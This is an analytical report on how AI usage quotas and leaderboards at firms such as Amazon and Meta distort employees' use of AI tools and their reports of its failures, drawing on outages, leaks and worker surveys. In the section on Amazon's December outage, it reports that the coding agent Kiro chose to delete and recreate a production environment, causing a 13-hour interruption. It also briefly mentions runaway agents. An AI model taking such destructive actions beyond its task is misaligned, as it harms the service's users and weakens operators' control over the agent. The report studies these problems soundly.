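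Developers have begun to build this assumption into automatic monitors. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a system developed at Amazon that scans conversations for signs of dissatisfaction, including a user asking the same thing again. The system multiplies each sign's weight by its confidence that the sign is present, and if the score reaches 0.7, a second program looks for the cause. Repetition has a weight of 0.8, so a repeated question is enough to trigger a diagnosis if the system is at least 88 per cent confident that it has seen one. The published test used 75 simulated conversations, so it did not try the system on real people with a quota to fill.

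An invented example shows how a quota would make such a monitor less reliable. Suppose that 1,000 ordinary queries include 50 repeats, and that 40 of those follow a bad answer, so 80 per cent of repeats indicate a failure. If staff add 200 repeats to reach their target, the monitor finds 250, and the same 40 bad answers account for only 16 per cent of them. Engineers who investigated a few dozen repeats and found nothing wrong would have good reason to turn the monitor off.

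The starting figure of 50 is realistic. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, classified the messages in more than a million ChatGPT conversations and found that 4.8 per cent repeated an earlier prompt without adding anything. The 200 extra repeats are a guess, because the Hong Kong study does not split its 31 per cent into repeated and off-task queries, so it cannot be used to work out how far the quota pushed repetition above 4.8 per cent.

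Users' follow-up messages are an imperfect sign of AI failure even without a quota. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku, 2026) reports that on Adobe Express, a design tool, the reformulation rate was 44.4 per cent in chat and 33.1 per cent in ordinary template search. Most of the chat users were adjusting a design they had already received, for example by asking for it to be bluer. Programs also struggle to recognise feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes a test of a small and now dated model on whole conversations. Of the messages the model flagged, 61 per cent did contain feedback, but it missed nearly two-thirds of the feedback that people had found. A quota adds another source of error, which varies with the calendar and the employer's policy as well as with the quality of the tool.

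That variation offers a partial remedy. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that employees may repeat a question to get a better answer, but they point out that repeats clustered near the monthly deadline and became rarer when the target fell, although the assistant had not changed. Bad answers alone would not produce these patterns. An analyst looking for failures could therefore concentrate on repeats from the first half of the month, when fewer people were rushing to meet the quota. A query repeated within a minute or two, with a word changed, is also more likely to be a real retry than an identical one submitted on the 30th. But the analyst has to know about the quota to do this. An outside provider that sees the queries but not the employer's policy would have no reason to make the correction.

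An AI that grades answers cannot yet fully replace the signal from users. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers, such as a database command that deletes all accounts instead of only inactive ones. They asked AI models to improve the answers, with and without simulated user feedback. The larger model fixed 96 per cent of the errors with feedback and 86 per cent without it. In cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the error, a stronger model asked to choose the better answer picked the corrected one just 55 per cent of the time. A repeated query with no explanation gives a developer much less information than feedback that names the mistake, so these figures overstate what a company loses when it can no longer interpret repeated queries. But they do suggest that some errors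 are noticed only because a user reacts to them.

### Complaints about time, and no data on errors

Headquarters halved the target because of complaints about the time it took, without looking at the logs. The result was good, since most of the queries that disappeared were padding, but headquarters learned nothing about the assistant. It could have used the stored text to find out which questions people kept having to ask again.

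These complaints are some evidence against the idea that a target silences people. But a complaint shared by a whole branch and passed on by its managers doesn't single anyone out, whereas an error report usually has one person's name on it. Gong and colleagues add in their January case note that the policy encouraged genuine feedback but employees concentrated on reaching the target. They don't describe what feedback the company wanted or how much it received.

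Neither document measures whether the assistant's answers were right, how often staff noticed wrong ones, or whether they told anyone about them. The researchers also don't know whether employees used the answers. The study shows that staff gamed the quota, which is strong evidence for the first step in the argument, that a target changes how people use a tool. It also shows how gaming can make an implicit signal unreliable. But it provides no evidence on whether the quota made staff less willing to report errors. An employee who pasted the same question 30 times on the last day of the month may still have told the IT department about every wrong answer they got on other days.

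The same logs could help answer that question. The researchers used a model to classify each message without the rest of the conversation, and none of the categories covered corrections or complaints about an answer. A second pass could count messages such as "that's the wrong product code" and compare branches before and after they lowered the target. If corrections per work-related query rose after the target was lowered, that would suggest the quota had discouraged people from making corrections, or that people in a hurry had not read the answers closely enough to object. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would also need the assistant's replies to check how many were wrong.

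## Amazon's weekly usage target, its leaderboard and its outages

The medical-device company's logs show how staff behaved under a quota, but not whether the assistant failed. Reporters have described several failures at Amazon that involved AI tools and what managers did about them, but no one has published data on how often Amazon's engineers report faults.

The evidence consists of leaked documents, accounts by unnamed employees and Amazon's statements, which often conflict. Most of it concerns Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon released in July 2025. Amazon both sells and uses Kiro, so it is both provider and deployer. An Amazon engineer who notices a fault works for the company that can fix it, so a report should need few steps to reach the people responsible.

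### A recommended tool and a weekly goal

In a November 2025 memo, two senior vice-presidents, Peter DeSantis and Dave Treadwell, told Amazon's engineers that Kiro was now the recommended AI tool for programming. Amazon would keep supporting the outside tools that staff already used but did not plan to add others. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors’, memo shows* quotes the memo, which Amazon confirmed. DeSantis and Treadwell also asked engineers for help and told them that "we use your feedback to aggressively improve" the tools, so Amazon officially invited complaints about Kiro from the start.

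Engineers did complain. By February 2026, about 1,500 employees had used an internal forum to back a call for Amazon to formally adopt Claude Code, a rival tool made by Anthropic. TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (2026), which draws on reporting by Business Insider, says teams needed formal approval before using outside tools on production code, the code that runs live services. Amazon had security reasons for this, since it has to protect its code and its customers' data.

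The forum thread is a good example of Hirschman's point that people who can't easily leave may speak up instead. But asking for a different AI tool is safer than saying that AI doesn't help, because an engineer who switched to Claude Code would still be using AI every week. The thread shows that many engineers were willing to criticise the company's choice of tool, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would have told a manager that they preferred to work without AI.

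Employees told the Financial Times in February that Amazon wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and that it tracked adoption closely. The newspaper did not say when the target began, so it is unclear whether it applied during the outages described below. A developer can meet the target with a single request a week, which leaves plenty of time to report faults, whereas the medical-device company's 200 queries a month took up hours. The target mainly affects developers who stop using AI, perhaps after a bad experience, because they lower the team's figure and are easy to identify.

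The limits on outside tools also make usage data harder to interpret. If engineers could choose freely and moved from Kiro to Claude Code, Amazon would know that something was wrong with Kiro. But an engineer who needs approval to switch may keep using Kiro and correct its mistakes.

### The December outage

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a 13-hour interruption to Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. Four people familiar with the event told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent Kiro make changes. Kiro concluded that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the software and settings that the service runs on.

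The damage was small by Amazon's standards. Amazon says in its published rebuttal that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. An AWS outage two months earlier lasted 15 hours and took down services such as Snapchat and Venmo. Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

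Amazon cites the lack of customer inquiries as a sign that the interruption hardly mattered, which is reasonable for a cost calculator in a single region. But because no customers wrote in about the 13-hour outage, everything Amazon learned about the failure had to come from its own staff and systems.

Employees also described an earlier disruption involving Amazon Q Developer, the company's older coding assistant. Amazon told the Financial Times that both cases were "user error, not AI error", but in its rebuttal it then called the claim of a second event at AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened in another part of Amazon. Amazon was therefore disputing only which division had the disruption.

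### Amazon's case for "user error"

Amazon attributed the December outage to a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to the engineer's account). Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default, but this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon said that any developer tool, or a person typing commands by hand, could have done the same damage with those permissions, and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

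The argument for restricting the role's permissions is serious because the restriction protects the service against careless engineers, faulty scripts and intruders as well as Kiro. Engineers can also test that a role is unable to delete an environment, whereas they can't confirm that a language model will never issue the command to delete one. If Amazon had blamed Kiro and adjusted its behaviour, it might have left the excessive permissions in place for the next tool.

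The broad permissions made the deletion possible, but they don't explain why Kiro chose to delete the environment to solve the problem it was working on. Cost Explorer would not have gone down without both the permissions and the bad decision. Even if "any tool could have done it", the people who manage Kiro need to know how often it makes such choices compared with an engineer doing the same job.

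Employees' accounts put more of the responsibility on the organisation. They said Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, and that the engineers in both incidents did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". If this account is right, "user error" is too narrow a label even for the human part of the failure, because an engineer doesn't decide alone what permissions an agent inherits. Amazon's remedy fits this account fairly well, since after the outage it made peer review mandatory for access to production systems and trained staff.

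### The March briefing note

In early March 2026 Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not complete purchases or see prices. Amazon attributed the failure to a faulty software deployment. Treadwell then asked staff to attend the normally optional weekly operations meeting on 10 March, telling them that the site's availability "has not been good recently".

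The briefing note for that meeting described a "trend of incidents" over several months. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of the trend, along with a "high blast radius", meaning that damage from one fault spread widely. The contributing factors it listed included new uses of generative AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". At least in this draft, someone preparing a meeting for senior managers had written down that AI was part of the problem.

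*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the document, and that someone had deleted the mention of AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The deletion may have been meant to protect the reputation of a product that Amazon sells, or it may have been an ordinary correction after a closer look showed that AI had played a smaller part than the first draft suggested. The published accounts do not show which explanation is correct.

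Amazon said publicly on 11 March that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, that none had involved AI-written code, and that AWS was not affected. In that one incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon's reply and the note could both be accurate, because the reply covers outages from a single week and the note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025.

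Amazon also says in its statement that the cause of that one incident was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had allowed a user error to spread further than it should have. This is harder to accept than the argument about Kiro's permissions. An AI tool gave wrong advice and an engineer acted on it, which most people would call an AI failure even if better safeguards would have contained the damage. The engineer might have made the same mistake by reading the old wiki page directly, but might also have noticed the page's date, which the tool's answer may not have shown.

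The Financial Times also reported that, under the briefing note, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon calls this false and told Fortune (2026) that these engineers do not need sign-off. It also says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims, but does not list them. CNBC obtained documents in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site, which may describe a narrower measure.

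Under a sign-off rule of the kind first reported, a second engineer would review each AI-assisted change and might notice faults the first had missed, and the approvals would leave a record of changes that involved AI. But the rule would apply only to changes that engineers declared to be AI-assisted. An engineer in a hurry could avoid the extra step by not mentioning the tool, and any fault in that change would then look like an ordinary human mistake.

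AI is also only one possible reason for the incidents. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their units had faced more "Sev2s" each day since the cuts. These are incidents that need a quick response to prevent an outage. Amazon denies that the cuts caused more outages. Fewer engineers would have less time to review code, whether people or AI wrote it, and nothing published separates that effect from that of the AI tools.

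### How a label changes the record

Amazon reviews incidents through a process it calls Correction of Error, in which teams examine what went wrong even if no customer noticed. The December outage went through this process, so the company has a record of it even though it was labeled "user error". But the outage could still be left out of a count of AI failures, because anyone counting outages caused by AI tools will probably search by recorded cause, and that search will miss an incident filed under access control.

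Suppose engineers make 1,000 changes in a quarter, 300 of them with AI help, and 30 changes lead to incidents. AI played a part in 12 of those incidents, but reviewers file eight of the 12 as user error and don't record that an AI tool was involved. The records would then link AI to at most four incidents instead of 12.

| | AI-assisted changes | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 300 | 700 |
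| Incidents that actually followed | 12 (4.0%) | 18 (2.6%) |
| Incidents as filed | 4 (1.3%) | 26 (3.7%) |

The AI-assisted changes actually caused incidents about one and a half times as often as the others, but in the files they look roughly a third as risky. An executive could therefore sincerely say that there was no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools. Amazon may well record AI involvement separately from cause, in which case its statement about mistakes rests on better data than this. Either way, a simple remedy is a form with one field for the cause and another for whether an AI tool took part, so that a reviewer can name the permissions as the cause and still record that an agent was involved.

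How a failure is labeled also affects who hears about it. Misconfigured access is reported to the people who manage permissions, and user error to the engineer and perhaps the people who run training. If the review had concluded that Kiro deletes things too readily, that finding would have gone to the team that builds Kiro. That team could also change the product for outside customers, some of whom will have set their own permissions too broadly.

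Records kept outside the company can overcount AI failures. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) classes the events as an AI incident and attributes them to inadequate review of AI-generated code at both the online store and AWS. An AI system wrote the entry's summary and reasoning, and the entry is dated the day before Amazon denied that any of the March incidents had involved AI-written code. A researcher counting AI failures would therefore find several severe ones in the OECD monitor, but perhaps none labelled that way in Amazon's records.

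Last Week in AWS, a publication that comments on Amazon's cloud business, praises Amazon for owning up to ordinary outages, usually with a short notice or a technical summary. It notes that Amazon responded differently when the press blamed AI, publishing two posts in three weeks to demand corrections. Some of the coverage did contain errors, such as the claim that AWS was involved in March, so the posts are not proof of bad faith. They do suggest that Amazon considers it more damaging to have a failure blamed on AI than on a person, and engineers who write incident reviews may draw the same conclusion from them.

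### KiroRank and the padding it produced

Early in 2026 Amazon began showing employees' token use on internal leaderboards. In May the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* reported that some employees were tokenmaxxing, using MeshClaw, an in-house system for creating agents, to inflate their totals.

This kind of padding is riskier than asking a chatbot needless questions, because MeshClaw agents can sort email, work in Slack and start code deployments on an employee's behalf. An agent run only to use up tokens can still make a serious mistake, and the employee who started it has little reason to check its output.

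Several employees worried about the agents' permissions. One said "the default security posture terrifies me" and refused to let the tool act unsupervised. A leaderboard would show that employee's caution only as low use, although a company deploying agents would want to hear such a warning.

Amazon told staff that it would not use token statistics in performance evaluations, and a person familiar with the matter said the company discouraged managers from judging people by them. Several employees still believed that their managers were watching the statistics. By then Amazon had stopped showing the figures team-wide, and only the employee and their managers could see them. That probably reduced competition between colleagues, but managers, whose opinion matters most to anyone afraid of looking reluctant, could still see the figures.

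One of the leaderboards, KiroRank, scored employees on their AI activity in Kiro. Amazon withdrew it in late May, and Treadwell told staff, "Please don’t use AI just for the sake of using AI." He said the ranking had begun with good intentions but had raised costs because people inflated their use. heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that Amazon described KiroRank as an unofficial test version built by a group of employees who wanted to draw attention to what AI could do. In *Amazon Shuts Down AI Leaderboard After Employee ‘Tokenmaxxing’* (2026), a spokesperson says that teams can decide how to use and track AI, and that the company tracks tokens to measure costs.

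404 Media reported that Amazon gave staff another explanation, announcing internally that the leaderboard had met its goal of encouraging people to use AI. The outlet also reported that employees suspected Amazon had closed it because it was wasteful and easy to cheat. Several admitted cheating, including one who said they had done so after managers told them they weren't using AI enough.

That last case is the clearest sign from Amazon of how pressure can destroy useful information. The employee's low use might have reflected a poor tool, unsuitable work or reluctance, and managers had a chance to find out which. Once the employee began cheating, they looked like a keen user in the figures, and managers could no longer learn anything from the low use. But this is one anonymous account, and it is unclear from it whether the employee had also tried to explain why they used AI so little.

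Amazon now uses a measure called "normalised deployments", which heise describes as how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. The Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees* describes it as counting AI-assisted code that ships. This measure is harder to inflate with pointless prompts, since somebody has to release the code. On either description, though, a change that breaks the checkout after release would still seem to count as successful use of AI, unless Amazon subtracts changes that engineers reverse.

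Meta's employee-made leaderboard, called Claudeonomics after Anthropic's Claude models, had the same problem on a larger scale. It covered more than 85,000 employees, who used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. The Pragmatic Engineer puts the cost at about $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, though Meta presumably pays much less. A Meta developer told the newsletter that careless use of AI seemed to have caused some outages, and that the developer behind one of them appeared to care more about the volume of code than its quality. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that pressure to use AI may contribute to failures as well as waste. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, defends heavy use. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, reports his claim that his best engineer spends the equivalent of his salary on tokens and is five to ten times as productive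 as a result. A ranking by tokens would not distinguish that engineer from a colleague whose agents used as many tokens to produce code that nobody needed.

### Engineers who spoke up, and faults nobody would hear about

There is no public evidence that the weekly target or KiroRank led anyone at Amazon to withhold a report of an AI failure. Engineers asked for a different tool on an internal forum, and some told reporters about their doubts, the outages and the cheating. The company investigated the December outage, discussed the March incidents in a large meeting and updated its internal guidance after the error with the wiki.

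Outages are a poor test of whether AI usage targets discourage people from reporting failures, because outages are hard to hide. When a shopping site stops taking orders, the company knows within minutes, whether or not an engineer speaks up. At Amazon, the dispute was over what caused the outages. Pressure to use AI would be more likely to suppress reports of minor faults, such as a bad suggestion that an engineer deletes or an agent's misreading of an instruction that someone catches in time. Amazon has published nothing about how many of these faults its staff notice or report.

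The senior employee who called the outages foreseeable did so after they had happened, and the Financial Times does not say whether that person or anyone else had warned a manager beforehand. It is therefore unclear whether the company failed to act on a warning or engineers saw a danger and kept it to themselves. Silence would fit the theory that targets discourage reporting, but it would also fit the ordinary reluctance to predict trouble with a colleague's project. The fact that employees spoke to the press anonymously doesn't help establish whether anyone had warned a manager, because staff at large companies rarely have permission to talk to reporters about outages.

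Amazon has since tried to make negative reports about AI respectable. In October 2026 it published *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a revised guideline for software engineers, written by one of its most senior engineers, that puts results ahead of the choice of tools. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) notes that Amazon wants employees to embrace AI but also to recognise when it doesn't help. The accompanying memo says that if AI tools bring no benefit to an engineer's work, "that is a finding, not a failing". It asks the engineer to write down the reasons, share them with colleagues and take them to a manager. This is close to an official channel for reporting that an AI tool doesn't work, and it treats such reports as good engineering judgement.

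The memo also criticises the measures Amazon had relied on. EconoTimes' *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (2026) summarises the memo's position as that token use and adoption can be useful signals, but making them targets may add cost or complexity. Shopify, a Canadian e-commerce company, uses usage data as a signal. It renamed its token leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. When an employee's spending suddenly jumps, it cuts off their access until they confirm that the spending was intentional. Its head of engineering told The Pragmatic Engineer that these cut-offs had caught runaway agents and exposed bugs in the company's own systems.

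But Amazon still monitors who uses AI. Neely (2026) points out in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, a short commentary by an adviser on AI governance, that in the same memo Amazon tells managers to look at the tenth percentile of AI adoption to find teams that are not embracing the tools. It also warns that individuals who don't adopt them are falling behind. Amazon does this because adoption currently correlates well with the results it cares about. But an engineer who follows the memo's advice, documents why Kiro is wrong for a particular system and stops using it there will drop towards that tenth percentile. The manager will see the lower number automatically, but will see the explanation only if someone passes it on.

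## What workers say about reporting AI errors under pressure to use AI

In its memo, Amazon asks engineers to write down when AI tools don't help, but engineers still have to guess how their managers will react. Several surveys in 2026 asked workers about this kind of pressure. Most came from companies that sell AI or workplace software, and press coverage often overstated the results.

### Fear of reporting a harmful output

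The survey that comes closest to asking about error reports is by Writer, which sells AI agents to businesses, and the research agency Workplace Intelligence. According to HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*, 28 per cent of employees had seen AI tools produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased. Three in ten felt unsafe telling their employer about harmful or unethical AI behaviour because they feared retaliation. Yet 90 per cent of executives believed employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI.

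HRreview places all 2,400 survey respondents in the UK. This is evidently wrong, since Writer names several countries, although its two lists differ. Its press release (Writer, 2026) lists the US, the UK, Ireland, Benelux, France and Germany, and dates the survey from 17 December 2025 to 25 January 2026. The download page for its report, *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026), lists the US, the UK, France, Germany and Australia. Some results also differ, such as the share of executives who doubt that they could stop a rogue agent, which is 35 per cent in the press release and 23 per cent on the download page. Neither includes the 28, 30 and 90 per cent figures, so the source for them here is HRreview's article.

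Half of the respondents were senior executives. The other 1,200, whom Writer calls employees, were split evenly between managers and non-managers, so only about 600 had a position like the billing clerk's. Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) adds that these employees were non-technical and already used AI at work. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports, from a Gallup survey of 23,717 people, that in February 2026 only half of employed Americans used AI in their job even a few times a year. Writer's survey therefore left out many workers, including anyone who had given up on AI after a bad mistake.

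The wording also matters because reporting "harmful or unethical" behaviour sounds like whistleblowing. An employee might be afraid to say that a hiring tool is biased but comfortable reporting a wrong invoice. People who don't fear retaliation may still not take ten minutes to write a report.

These figures can't be used to calculate a reporting rate, because HRreview gives no figure for how many employees who had seen a harmful output told anyone. Of 1,200 employees, about 336 had seen one and about 360 felt unsafe reporting one. About 100 people would be in both groups if the two answers were unrelated, but the overlap could be anything from zero to 336.

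The gap between executives and employees is also smaller than it looks. If 30 per cent of employees feel unsafe, up to 70 per cent may feel safe, and an executive who says that staff are comfortable may mean most of them. Still, an executive who believes staff are comfortable will probably take a lack of complaints as a sign that the tools work.

Writer's respondents had reason to worry about appearing reluctant to use AI. In the same survey, 77 per cent of executives warned that employees who refuse to become proficient in AI would not be considered for promotion, and 60 per cent planned to lay off people who can't or won't use it. According to HRreview, Writer warned that pressure to embrace AI could discourage people from speaking up if they fear looking resistant to innovation. This is the second step in the argument about adoption targets, but Writer offers it as an interpretation. To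 test it, the company would have had to compare employees under pressure with similar employees who weren't.

Writer also had a commercial reason to publish alarming results, because it sells tools for supervising AI agents. In Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study*, a Writer executive praises the agency for "driving lead velocity", which means bringing in potential customers faster. This commercial interest probably influenced which questions Writer asked and which answers it publicised, though it doesn't make the figures false.

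Managers' trust in AI may matter as much as employees' fear. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports on a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, conducted by the workplace media company Charter. A third of managers and executives trusted AI over their own judgment, compared with 16.3 per cent of employees. When an employee reports an AI error, a manager with that much trust in AI may suspect the employee before the AI. An employee can settle a dispute about an invoice by producing the order, but has no such proof when they think an AI tool has misjudged a customer's credit risk.

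### Going back to doing the work by hand

WalkMe, a subsidiary of the software company SAP, sells software that guides employees through other applications. It surveyed 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries. Its report *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026) says that 54 per cent of workers had bypassed AI tools and done a task manually "at least once in the past 30 days". Another 33 per cent had not used AI at all.

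WalkMe calls this "outright rejection", but the question doesn't support that description. An employee who used AI a hundred times in a month and wrote one delicate email without it would count among the 54 per cent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI*, adds the two groups together under a headline about 80 per cent of workers refusing adoption mandates. But Lichtenberg also notes that WalkMe doesn't regard the people who had never used AI as resisting it, because their employers had not reached them with training or support.

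Bypassing a tool is a workaround that can implicitly signal a fault. If the billing office could see that its clerks did every invoice over €4,000 by hand, it would know where to look. Under a usage target, a clerk could keep doing those invoices by hand and meet the target by using the agent for easy ones, so the monthly total wouldn't reveal the problem. The office could see the pattern only in a log that showed which jobs people kept away from the agent.

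Even then, someone would have to ask workers why they used AI for some tasks and not others. In the experiment at the Chinese online education company, sales staff who had a choice tended to use the AI tool for customers who were unlikely to buy and their usual methods for important ones. Imperial College London attributes this largely to a bias against AI among people who didn't yet know what the tool could do. A manager who saw the same pattern in the billing office could not tell from the log whether the clerks were biased against AI or had noticed the swapped digits.

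### Claiming more than the tool delivered

Workers may also exaggerate the benefits of AI. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees are lying about how much AI has helped them. Most surveys measure whether people exaggerate their own use or skill, which is slightly different.

In a survey by Visier, which sells workforce analytics, 48 per cent of workers admitted exaggerating their AI use or expertise and 45 per cent felt under pressure to use AI tools (McEachran, *Faking it*, 2026). In a survey by GCheck, which sells employee screening, 63 per cent admitted exaggerating their AI skills, and GCheck's *63% of Workers Admit to Exaggerating AI Skills* (2026) presents this as a reason for stronger screening. WalkMe's *The AI Confidence Trap* (2026) reports that a third of workers had pretended to be more skilled than they were. Canadian HR Reporter's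 *Nearly 1 in 3 Canadians admit to exaggerating AI skills at work* gives a similar figure from TD Bank, which has less to gain from the result.

| Survey | Who answered | What they admitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCheck, April 2026 | 1,500 full-time US workers | Lying about or exaggerating AI skills | 63% |
| Visier, published September 2026 | 1,000 US workers | Exaggerating AI use or expertise to colleagues or leaders | 48% |
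| WalkMe, June 2026 | 2,037 US workers who use AI | Pretending to be more skilled with AI than they are | 33% |
| TD Bank, 2026 | Canadians | Overstating their AI abilities at work | 32% |

The surveys' questions and samples differ so much that the range from 32 to 63 per cent is a poor guide to how common exaggeration is at any one employer. Visier's head of research, Andrea Derler, says that employees are more likely to exaggerate where employers have set mandates or seem to judge performance by AI use. This fits the claim that targets change behaviour. But employers may set mandates where staff know little about AI, and those staff would have more to exaggerate even without a mandate.

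In WalkMe's results, however, the share of workers who had pretended to know AI in a meeting fell from 45.2 per cent in 2025 to 28.3 per cent in 2026, while many large employers were introducing targets. People may have learned to use the tools and had less to fake. Pressure from targets did not lead to an overall rise in this kind of pretence.

Exaggeration can distort what an employer hears about AI in two ways. A clerk who claims to be an expert has a reason to hide the agent's mistakes, because colleagues may blame the clerk's instructions. A clerk who tells the manager in January that the agent saves an hour a day will find it awkward to report in February that it swaps digits, and the manager already has a favourable review on file. Half of WalkMe's respondents had at some point spent longer getting AI to do a task than it would have taken by hand. False praise keeps employers from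 learning which tasks those were.

### Whether admitting to AI use costs trust

A person who reports an AI tool's mistake usually reveals that they were using it. In six studies published in *The Leadership Quarterly*, Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker tested how supervisors react to AI use. *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes the game used in the first four. People recruited online wrote a social media post and reported how many minutes they had spent on it. A supervisor, who never saw the post, learned whether detection software had classified it as the worker's own, written by a language model, or copied from someone else.

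The supervisor could rely on the reported time or pay to check it. Relying on an honest report earned the supervisor $1.50, and relying on an exaggerated one earned nothing. Checking left the supervisor with $1.00. A supervisor who cared only about the money should have relied on the report if it had more than a two-thirds chance of being honest, since two-thirds of $1.50 is $1.00.

In the first study, 392 experienced managers relied on the report 68 per cent of the time when the worker had written the post, 24 per cent when AI had written it, and 11 per cent when it was copied. Supervisors who used AI themselves still penalised workers for using it.

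These managers were judging a claim about time worked, and some of their distrust may be specific to that claim, because AI can write a post in seconds and so makes it easy to exaggerate the time spent. A clerk who reports a swapped digit gains nothing by lying, and the manager can check the invoice. The drop from 68 to 24 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how managers would treat an error report, though workers also scored lower on general survey measures of trust when they had used AI.

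The employer's policy mattered. Blizovsky (2026), on the Israeli science site Hayadan, reports that supervisors trusted AI users less even when the organisation permitted AI, and that the penalty stopped being statistically significant only when the organisation explicitly encouraged its use. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, writes that the penalty remains even where employers encourage AI. This is a stronger claim than the result in the other two accounts, although a penalty too small to detect may still exist.

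Other research also suggests that management's approval matters. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, and people who disclosed using AI lost others' trust in every experiment, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Their paper, *The transparency dilemma*, argues that people see AI use as less legitimate. An employer that sets an adoption target gives AI use about as much legitimacy as it can.

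A target should therefore make it easier for workers to admit to using AI, which counts against the idea that targets discourage them from reporting its failures. But a clerk who reports the AI agent's mistake also tells the manager that a favoured tool has failed, and perhaps that the clerk nearly missed the mistake. None of these experiments measured how managers react to such reports.

The penalty for admitting AI use is more likely to matter when the tool is forbidden, because an employee who uses a banned chatbot to keep up can't report its mistakes without admitting they used it. HRreview reports that 16 per cent of the employees in Writer's survey used AI systems that their employer had explicitly banned. In WalkMe's survey, 78 per cent of executives wanted to discipline people for unapproved AI use, but 34 per cent of workers didn't know which tools their employer had approved.

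### Psychological safety and AI adoption

Psychological safety is a person's belief that they can ask questions, raise problems and admit mistakes without suffering for it. The concept comes from the management scholar Amy Edmondson, whose research in the 1990s linked it to speaking up and reporting errors. People would probably report fewer AI failures if adoption targets made them feel less safe.

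In *Safety First*, Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,257 employees of one multinational consulting firm to study how psychological safety relates to AI use. Of these employees, 56 per cent used AI in their work. Employees rated 11 statements, including "I won't receive criticism if I admit to an error or mistake." Several of the authors work for technology companies that help clients adopt AI.

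Employees who felt safer were more likely to use AI. Each extra point on the safety scale was associated with 30 per cent higher odds of using it, but most people's scores were close together, so a full point is a large difference. A more typical difference of 0.61 points (one standard deviation) corresponds to a rise in the share of users from about 56 to 60 per cent. Among people who already used AI, those who felt safer did not use it significantly more often and had not been using it for longer.

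If heavy users feel no safer than light users, as in the second result, a manager can't take high use on a dashboard as a sign that people are willing to report faults. The first result gives employers a practical reason to be careful with threats, since frightened employees may be less inclined to try AI.

Reich and colleagues measured everything at one point in time, so they can't tell whether psychological safety leads people to try AI or whether something else explains both. For example, employees who found AI useful might also have been happier in their teams, and the researchers did not control for perceived usefulness. All the data were self-reported and came from a single firm. The study didn't examine adoption targets or count error reports, so it can't show whether targets lower psychological safety or whether employees who felt safe reported more AI mistakes.

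### Complaints from people who want AI to fail

Some employees may have the opposite motive and exaggerate an AI tool's failures. In Writer's survey, 29 per cent of employees, and 44 per cent of those in Generation Z, admitted sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Angelo (2026) reports in *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* that some had tampered with performance reviews or produced poor work to make AI look less effective. A company that received complaints from these employees might withdraw a tool that worked.

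But Writer defines sabotage very broadly. Its definition includes entering company information into public AI tools and using unapproved ones, which are security problems but often mean that someone wants more AI. It also includes refusing to use AI, which may be a reasonable response to a bad tool. In Writer's earlier survey, the examples of sabotage included refusing to use AI outputs, and the employees' reasons included concerns about the quality of the tools. By that standard, rejecting an incorrect output, such as an invoice with the wrong amount, could count as sabotage.

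Only deliberately making AI look bad would produce false complaints, and neither Writer nor Angelo gives a separate figure for it. The saboteurs' reasons also varied, with 30 per cent fearing that AI would take their job, 28 per cent worrying about security and 26 per cent blaming a badly executed company strategy.

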